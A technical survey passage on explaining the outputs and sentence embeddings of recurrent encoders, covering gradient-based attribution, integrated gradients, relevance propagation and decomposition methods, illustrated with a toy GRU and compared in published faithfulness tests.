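Deleting a word gives the network a different and often ungrammatical sentence. The alternative is to leave the sentence intact and use the network's weights and recorded activations to work out how much of the result came from each word. Most methods that do this were developed for classifiers, so they explain a single number. For a sentence of $T$ words, this number is usually the score of a class $k$,

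$$s_k = w_k \cdot h_T + b_k,$$

where $h_T$ is the last hidden state, $w_k$ holds the learned weights of the class and $b_k$ is a constant. A sentence embedding is $h_T$ itself, with no class attached. To explain it, one needs either a vector for each word or a way to turn the embedding into one number.

### From one number to a whole vector

Choosing which number in an embedding to explain is awkward because the coordinates of a learned representation have no labels, as Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*. Users of a classifier know what each output stands for and can pick the class that interests them. Explaining every coordinate of a 4,096-number embedding for a ten-word sentence would produce 40,960 word scores, each about a quantity nobody can interpret.

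Crabbé and van der Schaar instead compare the embedding with itself. Let $f(X)$ be the embedding of the sentence $X$. They hold it fixed, let the input $\tilde X$ vary, and explain the number

$$g(\tilde X) = f(X) \cdot f(\tilde X).$$

The function $g$ is a sum of the coordinates of $f(\tilde X)$, weighted by their values for the original sentence, so strongly active coordinates count most. Many existing attribution methods can explain $g$. If a method's scores add up to the number it explains plus a constant, its word scores for $g$ add up to the squared length of the original embedding plus a constant. The omission score also measures similarity to the original embedding, but it ignores embedding length.

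The comparison can also involve other texts. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) presents a method for finding the features that make a representation similar to one set of examples and dissimilar to another, with both sets chosen by the user. For a sentence encoder, the method could show which words place a review closer to complaints than to praise. The scores depend on the chosen examples as well as the encoder.

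A third option is to keep the full matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian. It has one row per coordinate of the embedding and one column per number in the input, and each entry gives the rate at which that coordinate changes with that input. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, use such matrices to explain the dot product of two embeddings. For inputs $a$ and $b$, with neutral reference inputs $r_a$ and $r_b$, they derive

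$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \sum_{i,j} (a - r_a)_i \,(J_a^\top J_b)_{ij}\, (b - r_b)_j.$$

$J_a$ and $J_b$ are Jacobians averaged over a straight path from the reference to the actual input. Each term corresponds to a pair of input numbers, one from each sentence, and adding the terms for two words gives a score for that word pair. In one example, the method links "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other.

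The equation is exact only if the references have embeddings of zero, so Möller and colleagues shift all the embeddings and fine-tune the model again. They tested the method on transformers, but it requires only a differentiable encoder. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a later version gives approximate scores for unadjusted models.

### An exact split of the toy embedding

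In the toy encoder, each word adds z times its candidate to the state, and each later word multiplies what is already there by 1 − z. The final contributions for "Dogs chase cats" are therefore:

| Word | What it adds | What later words keep | Contribution to the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.8 × (1, 0) | 0.5 × 0.5 | (0.2, 0) |
| chase | 0.5 × (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 0.25) |
| cats | 0.5 × (1, 0) | everything | (0.5, 0) |

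They add up to the embedding, (0.7, 0.25).

Splitting the embedding into word contributions also splits any number that depends linearly on it. For example, the score for a class with weights (2, −1) and no constant term is 1.15, to which "dogs" contributes 0.4, "chase" −0.25 and "cats" 1. The embedding's squared length, 0.5525, is its dot product with itself, so it splits into 0.14 from "dogs", 0.0625 from "chase" and 0.35 from "cats".

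The dot product of two sentence embeddings can be split among pairs of words in the same way. "Cats chase dogs" has the embedding (0.85, 0.1), and its dot product with the original sentence's embedding, (0.7, 0.25), is 0.62. Of this, 0.4 comes from pairing "cats" in the original sentence with "dogs" in the new one. The encoder represents both animals by the same candidate and gives most weight to the last animal in each sentence, so the two sentences look similar mainly because each ends with an animal.

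The split is exact because a word's candidate and gate depend on that word alone. A real GRU allows the same expansion,

$$h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} (1 - z_k)\Big) \odot z_t \odot \tilde h_t,$$

and the terms still add up. But the network computes $z_t$ and $\tilde h_t$ from the previous state as well as from the current word. The term for "cats" therefore contains some influence from "dogs" and "chase", and the formula doesn't separate it out.

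Some trained networks come close to the toy example. *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (Levy, Lee and colleagues, 2018) expanded the LSTM's cell state in this way and then removed parts of the network to see which mattered. It measured next-word prediction by perplexity, where lower is better. In a medium-sized configuration, the full LSTM scored 83.9. Making the candidates depend only on the current word gave 80.5, and making the gates do so as well gave 83.3. Removing the gates altogether raised perplexity to 140.9.

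The cell state of the version with both restrictions splits as cleanly as the toy's. In a larger configuration, however, this version scored worse than the LSTM, at 82.9 against 78.8. The experiment shows that a builder can often choose an encoder that is easier to explain, but it does not make the split exact for an already trained standard LSTM.

### Gradients

The gradient of a score with respect to a word vector $e_t$ gives the rate at which the score would change with each number in that vector. One run of the network and one backward pass produce the gradients for all the words, whereas deletion needs a separate run for each word. In one common method, gradient times input, the word score is

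$$\phi_t = e_t \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_t}.$$

Gradient times input is based on linear models, where each input contributes exactly its coefficient times its value. The gradient takes the place of the coefficient. If we treat the toy encoder's candidates as the inputs and hold its gates fixed, the encoder is linear, and gradient times input gives each candidate's exact contribution.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, used first derivatives to estimate how much a unit contributes to the meaning of a phrase or sentence. In their later study of erasing words, Li and colleagues objected that this approach makes the overly strong assumption that the score is a linear combination of the inputs.

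Some researchers use the length of the gradient or the sum of its squares instead. These scores are never negative, so they can't distinguish a word that supports a class from one that counts against it. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, found that squared gradients gave relatively high scores to "thrilling" and "must-see" when the class to be explained was "very negative". Such a score measures how sensitive the result is to a word, not how much the word contributed. Gradient times input keeps the sign. *ABLE* (2026) applies it to large language models, partly because it takes little compute.

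### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes around the actual input, so it can miss an input's contribution where the function has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example equivalent to $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so the input seems to have contributed nothing. The same happens in an LSTM when a word pushes a gate or a tanh close to its limit.

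Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the right contribution, 1. In general, the contributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For text, a word's contribution is the sum of the contributions of all the numbers in its vector. When the encoder outputs an embedding, $F$ can be a single coordinate or a similarity. Alternatively, one can compute the integrated Jacobian, which covers all the coordinates at once.

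The result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros for each word. No real word has this vector, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) applied the method to LSTMs with a sequence of full stops as the baseline. They chose this after much experimentation and discussion with the method's creators, but still had to discard about 6% of one set of reviews because of numerical problems.

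A program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but an LSTM translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They explained the probability of each word that system produced. In its German translation of "good morning ladies and gentlemen", the method attributed "und" mostly to "and".

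### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score and divides it among the units that produced it, then divides each unit's share among the units below, until it reaches the word vectors. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) compares this to working out how much of a person's income comes from each of two positions. If unit $j$ adds up inputs $a_i w_{ij}$ and has relevance $R_j$, then the relevance of unit $i$ below it is

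$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j} + \epsilon_j}\, R_j.$$

The small constant $\epsilon_j$ has the same sign as the sum and keeps the denominator away from zero. Without it, inputs of 10 and −9.9 would receive 100 and −99 times the relevance of the unit they feed. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what $\epsilon_j$ and the network's constant terms absorb.

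An LSTM also multiplies units by gates, and the formula above doesn't cover products. For $p = g \times c$, where $g$ is a gate and $c$ the value it controls, Arras and colleagues proposed the rule

$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_c = R_p.$$

They reason that the gate has already had its effect, because it set how much of $c$ went into the sum above, and that amount determines how much relevance comes back. The rule treats the gates as fixed weights that differ from sentence to sentence.

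The first coordinate contributes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 to the toy score of 1.15. That coordinate is the sum of 0.2 left over from "dogs" and 0.5 from "cats", so its relevance of 1.4 divides into 0.4 for "dogs" and 1 for "cats". The second coordinate has a relevance of −0.25, all of which goes to "chase". These values are the same as in the exact split. But in a real network, part of each candidate's relevance goes back to the previous hidden state, and from there to earlier words.

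Relevance can be negative. The same word can also have different signs in different contexts, which a fixed list of word scores could not represent. When Arras and colleagues explained the class "very negative", "n't" counted against the class before "waste" and in favour of it before "funny".

The method depends on how a network computes its output, and not just on what the output is. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks,

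$$\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The two are equal for every input, but relevance propagation gives different scores for them, while integrated gradients gives the same ones. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. It is undesirable if the scores are meant to describe the encoder's behaviour, but someone who wants to know how this particular network works may expect the two to differ.

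### What survives the forget gates

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, first scored each word by how much the cell state changed when the network read it. This ignores what happens afterwards, since later forget gates may erase the change, and the scores produced many false positives. Their improved method, cell decomposition, expands the cell state into one part per word:

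$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_j \odot \tilde c_j.$$

The part $e_j$ is what the network added to the cell at word $j$, multiplied by every later forget gate. If there are four later forget gates, all at 0.5, a sixteenth of the original value is left.

To get from the cell state to a class score, the LSTM applies a tanh, the output gate and the class weights. The tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs, so Murdoch and Szlam add the parts in reading order and give each word the increase that it causes:

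$$\phi_j = w_k \cdot \Big(o_T \odot \Big[\tanh\Big(\sum_{m \le j} e_m\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{m < j} e_m\Big)\Big]\Big).$$

Without the class weights, the same formula gives each word a vector, and these vectors add up to $h_T$. For the GRU, *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) replaces the forget gates with the update gates and drops the tanh and the output gate. On the toy encoder, this version gives the exact split.

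Murdoch and Szlam used their scores to find phrases that consistently pushed an LSTM towards one class. A simple program that searched Yelp reviews for these phrases classified 86.5% correctly, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM. Some of its errors on film reviews came from ignoring context. It labelled one negative review positive because of the phrase "is a great", although the sentence went on to complain that Hollywood had squandered the opportunity. It made the same error on another negative review because of the phrase "witty dialogue".

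Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, split the hidden state directly. Let $\alpha_t$ be the fraction of the old state that the network keeps at word $t$, and let $P_t$ be the product of these fractions over all the words after $t$, with $P_T = 1$. The contribution of word $t$ is then

$$P_t \odot h_t - P_{t-1} \odot h_{t-1},$$

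which is what survives to the end from the state after the word, minus what survives from the state before it.

For a GRU, $\alpha_t$ is $1 - z_t$. For an LSTM, Du and colleagues approximate it by $f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$, which ignores the tanh. The result can be well above 1, so it isn't always a fraction. If a unit's output gate opens from 0.1 to 0.9 while its forget gate stays at 1, the formula gives 9.

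The contributions add up to $h_T$ whatever values we choose for $\alpha_t$, because each word's term cancels part of the next one. Setting $\alpha_t$ to 1 makes each contribution the change in the hidden state at that word, and setting it to 0 attributes all of $h_T$ to the last word. This completeness is therefore a useful check on the arithmetic, but poor evidence that the split among the words is right.

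For each word in the toy sentence, the table compares the change in the state at that word, the part of that change that remains at the end of the sentence, and the difference between the full embedding and the embedding without the word.

| Word | Change in the state | Surviving part | Difference after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (0.8, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| chase | (−0.4, 0.5) | (0, 0.25) | (−0.2, 0.25) |
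| cats | (0.3, −0.25) | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, −0.25) |
| Sum | (0.7, 0.25) | (0.7, 0.25) | (0.3, 0) |

The methods attribute forgetting to different words. "Cats" halves the verb coordinate, and this loss counts against "cats" in the first and last columns but reduces the contribution of "chase" in the middle one. All the numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The middle column shows where the content of the embedding came from, and the last column is the one to use for predicting what happens when a word is removed.

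### Separating a phrase from its interactions

In the method of Du and colleagues, the score of a phrase is the sum of its words' scores, so it can't show separately how the words modify each other. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced, is designed to do this. For a chosen phrase, it divides every hidden state and cell state into two parts,

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t.$$

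The part $\beta$ comes from the phrase alone, and $\gamma$ contains everything that involves other words. The phrase's score for class $k$ is $w_k \cdot \beta_T$.

The difficulty is that gates and candidates are non-linear functions of sums, such as $\tanh(y_1 + y_2)$, where $y_1$ might come from the phrase and $y_2$ from other words. Murdoch and colleagues divide the result by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging the increase that each one causes. For two inputs, the share of $y_1$ is

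$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big].$$

If $y_1 = 2$ and $y_2 = -1$, the total is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. The share of $y_1$ is about 1.24 and the share of $y_2$ about −0.48.

Once every gate and candidate is a sum, the products in the LSTM can be multiplied out. Write the input gate as $i_P + i_O$ and the candidate as $\tilde c_P + \tilde c_O$, with $P$ for the phrase and $O$ for the other words. Then

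$$i \odot \tilde c = i_P \tilde c_P + i_P \tilde c_O + i_O \tilde c_P + i_O \tilde c_O.$$

Only the first term goes into $\beta$. The two middle terms, which are interactions between the phrase and its context, go into $\gamma$ with the last term. The product of one of the network's constant terms and something from the phrase counts as part of the phrase, but the product of two constants does not. The method repeats this at each word until it reaches $\beta_T$.

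Their main example is negation. The LSTM had learned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Murdoch and colleagues searched the training data for short negated phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". For each one they computed

$$\text{interaction} = \text{score(whole phrase)} - \text{score(negation)} - \text{score(negated part)}.$$

Suppose that "isn't" scores −1, "a bad film" scores −2 and the whole phrase scores +1 (these numbers are invented). The interaction is then +4, because the phrase is much more positive than the sum of its parts. In the real LSTM, phrases that negated something bad had clearly different interactions from phrases that negated something good, and both groups lay towards the extremes of all the interactions measured. The LSTM had evidently learned more than a fixed negative value for "not".

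The method can also find a positive phrase inside a negative one. For "used to be my favorite", it gave a strongly positive score to "my favorite" and a strongly negative one to "used to be".

Because $\beta_T$ is a vector, contextual decomposition can describe a phrase's contribution to an embedding without reference to any class. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors over all occurrences of a word or of an interaction between two words, then found their nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. The neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny". Murdoch and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. The network was trained only to predict sentiment, so the vectors may not reflect other aspects of meaning.

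The separation between phrase and context is incomplete because other words can still change $\beta_t$ through the output gate. Murdoch and colleagues did not decompose this gate because doing so did not improve their results. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) describes the method as an approximation and identifies how it divides credit between a phrase and its interactions as another source of error.

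### Why the gates make every split a convention

The problem appears even in a single product. Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a candidate value of 0.8 to give 0.4, and we treat the two as separate inputs. The table shows how much credit each gets under several rules. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares the three versions of relevance propagation.

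| Rule | Credit for the gate | Credit for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Relevance propagation, all to the candidate | 0 | 0.4 |
| Relevance propagation, equal shares | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Relevance propagation, in proportion to the two values | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Gradient times input assigns twice the actual total because it credits each factor with the whole product. The other rules all assign a total of 0.4, and the network's output is the same in every case, so neither the total nor the output can be used to choose between them.

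How credit is divided between the gate and the candidate affects the word scores whenever different words control the two. For example, an earlier "not" may reduce a gate that controls what the network stores at "good". If the candidate gets all the credit, "not" gets none for this effect, though it can still get credit for any influence it has on the candidate.

In a 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues argue for this rule by expanding the product of gate and candidate around the nearest point where it is zero. A gate computed with the logistic function never reaches zero, so the nearest such point has the same gate value and a candidate of zero. Moving from there to the actual values changes only the candidate, which therefore gets all the credit. But the argument is exact only if the candidate is a linear or ReLU function, and a standard LSTM uses tanh. It also depends on choosing to measure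 contributions from the nearest zero.

They also designed LSTMs that are easier to explain. In one version, the forget gate is always 1, the candidates are always positive and depend only on the current word, and the other gates receive no direct input from that word. Relevance can then reach a word only through its candidate, and positive and negative contributions can't cancel out in the cell. However, the gates still respond to earlier words, so assigning the gates no relevance is still a choice.

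General principles still leave a choice between attribution methods. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and inputs 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ determines the minimum all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs could change gives each input half. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

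They did argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its class that satisfies certain reasonable conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under several other sets of conditions. Such a proof gives someone a reason to prefer the method only if they have reason to accept the conditions.

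### Counting the coordinates each word wins

Encoders with max pooling allow a much simpler measure. Each coordinate of the sentence vector comes from the hidden state in which it is largest, so one can count how many coordinates each word's hidden state supplies. Conneau and colleagues did this for their two-directional LSTM. Before training, the counts were fairly even, though somewhat higher at the first and last positions. After training, more coordinates came from the words that carry most of the meaning. They illustrate this with a few sentences but don't measure it over a corpus.

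The toy sentence has the max-pooled embedding (0.8, 0.5). "Dogs" and "chase" each supply one coordinate and "cats" supplies none, although "cats" contributed most when the last state was the embedding. A word's importance can therefore change greatly with how the encoder combines its states, even if the recurrent network is the same.

A count treats a narrow win like a clear one. It also credits a position rather than the word alone, since each hidden state includes information from the rest of the sentence, as Conneau and colleagues note. If we delete "chase" from the toy sentence, the max-pooled embedding becomes (0.9, 0). The first coordinate rises, although "chase" had not won it, because "chase" had been reducing how much information from "dogs" reached the state at "cats". We still have to trace a winning value back through the gates to find out which words produced it.

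## Which word scores are accurate?

Two scoring methods can disagree about the same word in the same network, and there is no list of correct scores to check them against. Human judgement can't replace such a list, because it shows what people attend to rather than what the network uses. Poerner and colleagues give the example of "Kolstad", a surname in a collection of newsgroup posts. Eleven of its thirteen appearances are in posts about electronics, so a network that sorts posts by topic probably learns to treat the name as evidence for electronics. In one such post, relevance propagation marked the name as relevant and the human annotator did not, but the method's score may well be accurate for the network.

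Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, because they look more sensible when the model is right, but they would not show which words the model relied on.

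### Hybrid documents

Poerner and colleagues built a test that doesn't require people to judge individual words. They split newsgroup posts on twenty topics into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them into hybrid documents of ten. Each sentence keeps the topic label of the post it came from. A trained classifier then assigns each hybrid document to a topic, and a scoring method ranks the words by their contribution to that topic. The method scores a hit if its top-ranked word is in a sentence labelled with that topic.

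The researchers did the same with positive and negative Yelp reviews, but because there are only two classes, even a randomly chosen word scores a hit 66% to 70% of the time. On the newsgroups, a random word scores a hit only about 20% of the time, which makes it much easier to tell methods apart. The researchers discarded the 14% to 20% of newsgroup hybrids that received a topic matching none of their sentences.

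### Finding the subject of a verb

The other test uses unmodified sentences from Wikipedia. A network reads the words before a verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. If the prediction is correct, the method should give its highest score to the verb's subject. For example, "the link provided by the editor above" is followed by the singular "encourages" because the subject is "link", so a method that scores "editor" highest is wrong.

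The table gives the percentage of hits for some of the methods. The agreement columns cover only correct predictions. The convolutional network, which detects short word patterns and applies max pooling, was used only in the newsgroup test. DeepLIFT works like relevance propagation, but distributes the difference between the class score and the score for a baseline input of zeros. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, runs the network on 3,000 random substrings of one to six words, fits a linear model to the results, and uses that model's weights as the word scores.

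| Method | Newsgroups, GRU | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, convolutional | Agreement, GRU | Agreement, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 82 | 79 | 89 | 90 | 86 |
| DeepLIFT | 82 | 78 | 89 | 91 | 85 |
| LIMSSE | 85 | 83 | 89 | 62 | 67 |
| Cell decomposition | 75 | 77 | – | 84 | 86 |
| Integrated gradients | 81 | 60 | 89 | 90 | 78 |
| Gradient times input | 79 | 59 | 89 | 81 | 73 |
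| Setting one word vector to zero | 78 | 60 | 82 | 91 | 86 |
| Deleting one word | 78 | 54 | 82 | 81 | 79 |
| Size of the gradient | 45 | 25 | 79 | 48 | 63 |
| Always the last word | – | – | – | 66 | 66 |
| Random word | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 27 |

Almost any method explains the convolutional network well, but the LSTM is much harder to explain. The accuracy of gradient size as a word score falls from 79% for the convolutional network to 25% for the LSTM, barely above chance. Poerner and colleagues suspect that it does badly because it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. That can't be the whole reason, since the same defect applies to the convolutional network. Integrated gradients hardly improve on gradient times input for the newsgroup LSTM, although they are meant to solve the problem of saturated units. The approximation may have been too coarse, since it used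 50 points on the line and Sundararajan and colleagues had needed 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system.

Poerner and colleagues also tested two quasi-recurrent networks, which combine convolution with a simplified recurrence. Across all four networks in the agreement test, relevance propagation found the subject in 86% to 91% of cases. Deleting one word found it in 79% to 81%, and always choosing the last word found it in 66% to 67%. Setting the word's vector to zero worked better than deleting the word, at 85% to 91%, possibly because an empty placeholder disturbs the syntax less than removing the word entirely. LIMSSE, the best method on the newsgroup hybrids, was no better here than choosing the last word. It analyses only six words at a time, so it can't detect longer dependencies.

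Redundancy between words makes single-word deletion less accurate on the newsgroup hybrids, as it did with "dogs" and "cats" in the toy sentence. Deleting seven consecutive words at a time and averaging the effects raised the LSTM's hit rate from 54% to 77%.

### Why cell decomposition depends on the network

Cell decomposition tracks what each word added to the cell state as it passes through the later forget gates. It was among the best methods for LSTMs, with 92% on the Yelp hybrids and 86% on agreement. For GRUs, it reached only 79% on the Yelp hybrids, compared with 92% for relevance propagation.

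Poerner and colleagues explain this by how gated networks carry information forward. The network adds to its stored state, but the old state also influences the gates and candidates that are multiplied together at the next word. Cell decomposition detects only the information carried by addition. Earlier work had suggested that GRUs often reorganise their long-term memory abruptly, in which case much of the information would be carried through the gates and candidates instead.

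Cell decomposition has a different problem with the quasi-recurrent networks. Their recurrence is purely additive, but each added value comes from a window of five words, and the method may credit the wrong word in the window. Tests on hybrid documents miss this error because the neighbouring word is usually in the same sentence and still counts as a hit. The method's hit rates for the two quasi-recurrent networks were 79% and 80% on hybrids, but 36% and 51% on 188 ordinary newsgroup posts for which people had listed the relevant words. Such lists may not reflect what a network uses, but here they revealed an error that the automatic test had missed.

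### How good is the ground truth?

Both tests assume that the evidence is where the label indicates, but it can be elsewhere. A positive review can contain a negative sentence. In "few if any events in history", the test counts "events" as the correct clue that the verb will be plural, but "few" is also a reasonable clue. Poerner and colleagues accept that this makes the absolute percentages unreliable, but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid.

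Their reply works if the errors affect all methods equally, but there is reason to doubt this for agreement. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues analyzed had short-range units that encoded the number of the nearest noun. If another LSTM has similar units, it may predict the verb correctly in "the boy near the car greets" partly because of "car". A faithful method would then give "car" some credit and might rank it first, which the test would count as a miss.

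Jacovi and Goldberg object in principle to human-provided labels because such labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should do. They also list Poerner and colleagues among those who do not clearly separate faithfulness from plausibility. That seems too harsh for the hybrid document test. In that test, the top word should be evidence for the class that the network chose, whether or not a person would have chosen it, so "Kolstad" in an electronics sentence would count. The agreement test also has a version for wrong predictions, in which the top word should be a noun with the number that the network predicted. Relevance propagation picked such a noun in 52% to 63% of cases, compared with 12% or 13% for a random word.

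Both tests score a method only on its top-ranked word. A method that puts nearly all its weight on one relevant word gets the same point as one that spreads its weight over half the document, as long as both top words are in the right place. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the rest of a ranking, or the sizes and signs of the scores, are accurate.

### Removing the highest-scored words

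Deletion tests cover more of the ranking and require no assumption about where the evidence is. If the scores are faithful, removing the highest-scoring words should change the network's decision faster than removing others. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) reports that relevance propagation did better than gradient size in such a test on a convolutional network.

In 2017, Arras and colleagues repeated the test on a bidirectional LSTM that sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes. They took 1,849 sentences of at least ten words and set up to five word vectors per sentence to zero. In correctly classified sentences, they started with the words that scored highest for the true class and measured how far accuracy fell. In misclassified sentences, they started with the lowest-scoring words, which should be the ones that misled the network, and measured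 how far accuracy rose. Relevance propagation caused the largest changes in both cases. Squared gradients did worse than random choice on the misclassified sentences because they are never negative, so their lowest scores go to words with little influence either way.

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compared more methods on the same LSTM by removing up to three words. In the table, 0 is the effect of removing random words, and 100 is the effect of removing the words whose individual deletion most changes the probability of the true class. Ranking words by individual deletion has an unfair advantage because it uses nearly the same operation as the test.

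| Method | Highest first, sentences classified correctly | Lowest first, sentences classified wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, all credit to the candidate | 97 | 49 |
| Relevance propagation, in proportion to the two values | 15 | 11 |
| Relevance propagation, equal shares | −3 | 3 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |

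Relevance propagation is either nearly the best method or no better than chance, depending on how it divides credit between a gate and the value the gate controls.

It also explains a result that seems to contradict the others. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, ran a deletion test on an LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and setting one word to zero tied for first place, while relevance propagation and DeepLIFT did worse. But the researchers had passed relevance through the gates using the ordinary gradient rule, which credits both the gate and the candidate with the whole product. Arras, Osman and colleagues object that relevance then no longer adds up to the score it should explain, so these results for recurrent networks are inconclusive. Ancona and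 colleagues mention that relevance propagation can work on LSTMs with a different rule for products. The two teams tested different versions of relevance propagation, and only the version that gives gates no credit ranks above the other methods.

### What deletion can and can't measure

Deletion tests have the same weakness as the omission score, since the network may be reacting to the broken input rather than to the loss of the word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this by calling scores faithful only if they predict the effect of a change to the input within some tolerance and the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. Deletion tests on an ordinary LSTM fail the second condition because it wasn't trained on sentences with words deleted.

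One response is to remove the top-scored features from the training data as well and retrain the network, so that it learns from inputs with gaps. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls this procedure ROAR. But a retrained network may work without the features the original relied on, as Li and colleagues found when they removed coordinates of the word vectors.

Even if every shortened sentence were normal input, one score per word could not always predict the effect of every deletion. In the toy encoder, "Dogs chase cats" has a score of 1.15 for the class with weights (2, −1). Deleting "dogs" lowers the score by 0.4 and deleting "cats" lowers it by 0.85, but deleting both lowers it by 1.65 rather than by the sum, 1.25. No pair of scores for the two words can predict all three results. In a later version of their study, Ancona and colleagues prove that when inputs are removed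 by setting them to zero, none of the methods they compare can predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs, unless the network behaves linearly.

They conclude that removing one input at a time best identifies the few most important inputs, while integrated gradients better capture the combined effect of many inputs. A ranking of methods therefore depends partly on how many words the test removes.

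### Networks whose workings are known

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using networks for which they know the correct scores. Arras, Osman and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two marked numbers in a sequence. For $a - b$, a faithful method should give the first marked number a score of $a$, the second a score of $-b$, and all other numbers zero. They trained 50 networks for each task and measured how closely the scores followed these values.

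Four methods gave nearly perfect scores on addition: relevance propagation with no credit for gates, gradient times input, contextual decomposition, and setting one input to zero. On subtraction, where the network has to remember which number came first, only relevance propagation and gradient times input remained nearly perfect. Setting inputs to zero gave scores whose correlation with the second number was −0.69 instead of −1, and put only a quarter of the total weight on the two numbers that mattered. Arras, Osman and colleagues think this happened because the networks had always been given two marked numbers in training. Contextual decomposition, which had done well on film reviews, also failed, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.50 instead of 1 and −1. Arras, Osman and colleagues suggest that it splits the gates inaccurately when the gates are close to 0 or 1.

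Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, went further and set LSTM weights by hand. One task was to decide whether a string of letters contains an "a" followed at any distance by a "b", or one of three similar pairs. Hao built two LSTMs that solve it perfectly. One counts letters and pairs in its cell state. The other clears its cell state at each letter and simulates an automaton, a machine that updates its state with each letter it reads.

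Any string of these letters is valid input, so it remains valid after a letter is deleted. Hao repeatedly removed the top-scored letter, recomputing the scores each time, until no pair was left. The table gives the percentage of the string that had to be removed, so lower is better.

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
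| Setting one letter to zero | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random letter | 96.1 | 96.1 |

On the automaton network, relevance propagation assigned all relevance to the last letter and did no better than chance, even with the gate rule that works best on reviews. For the string "aacb", it credited only the "b" in both networks, although the pair also needs an "a". Setting one letter to zero also missed the contribution of the "a"s in the counting network, where it gave each "a" a score of 0 because the other "a" still completes the pair.

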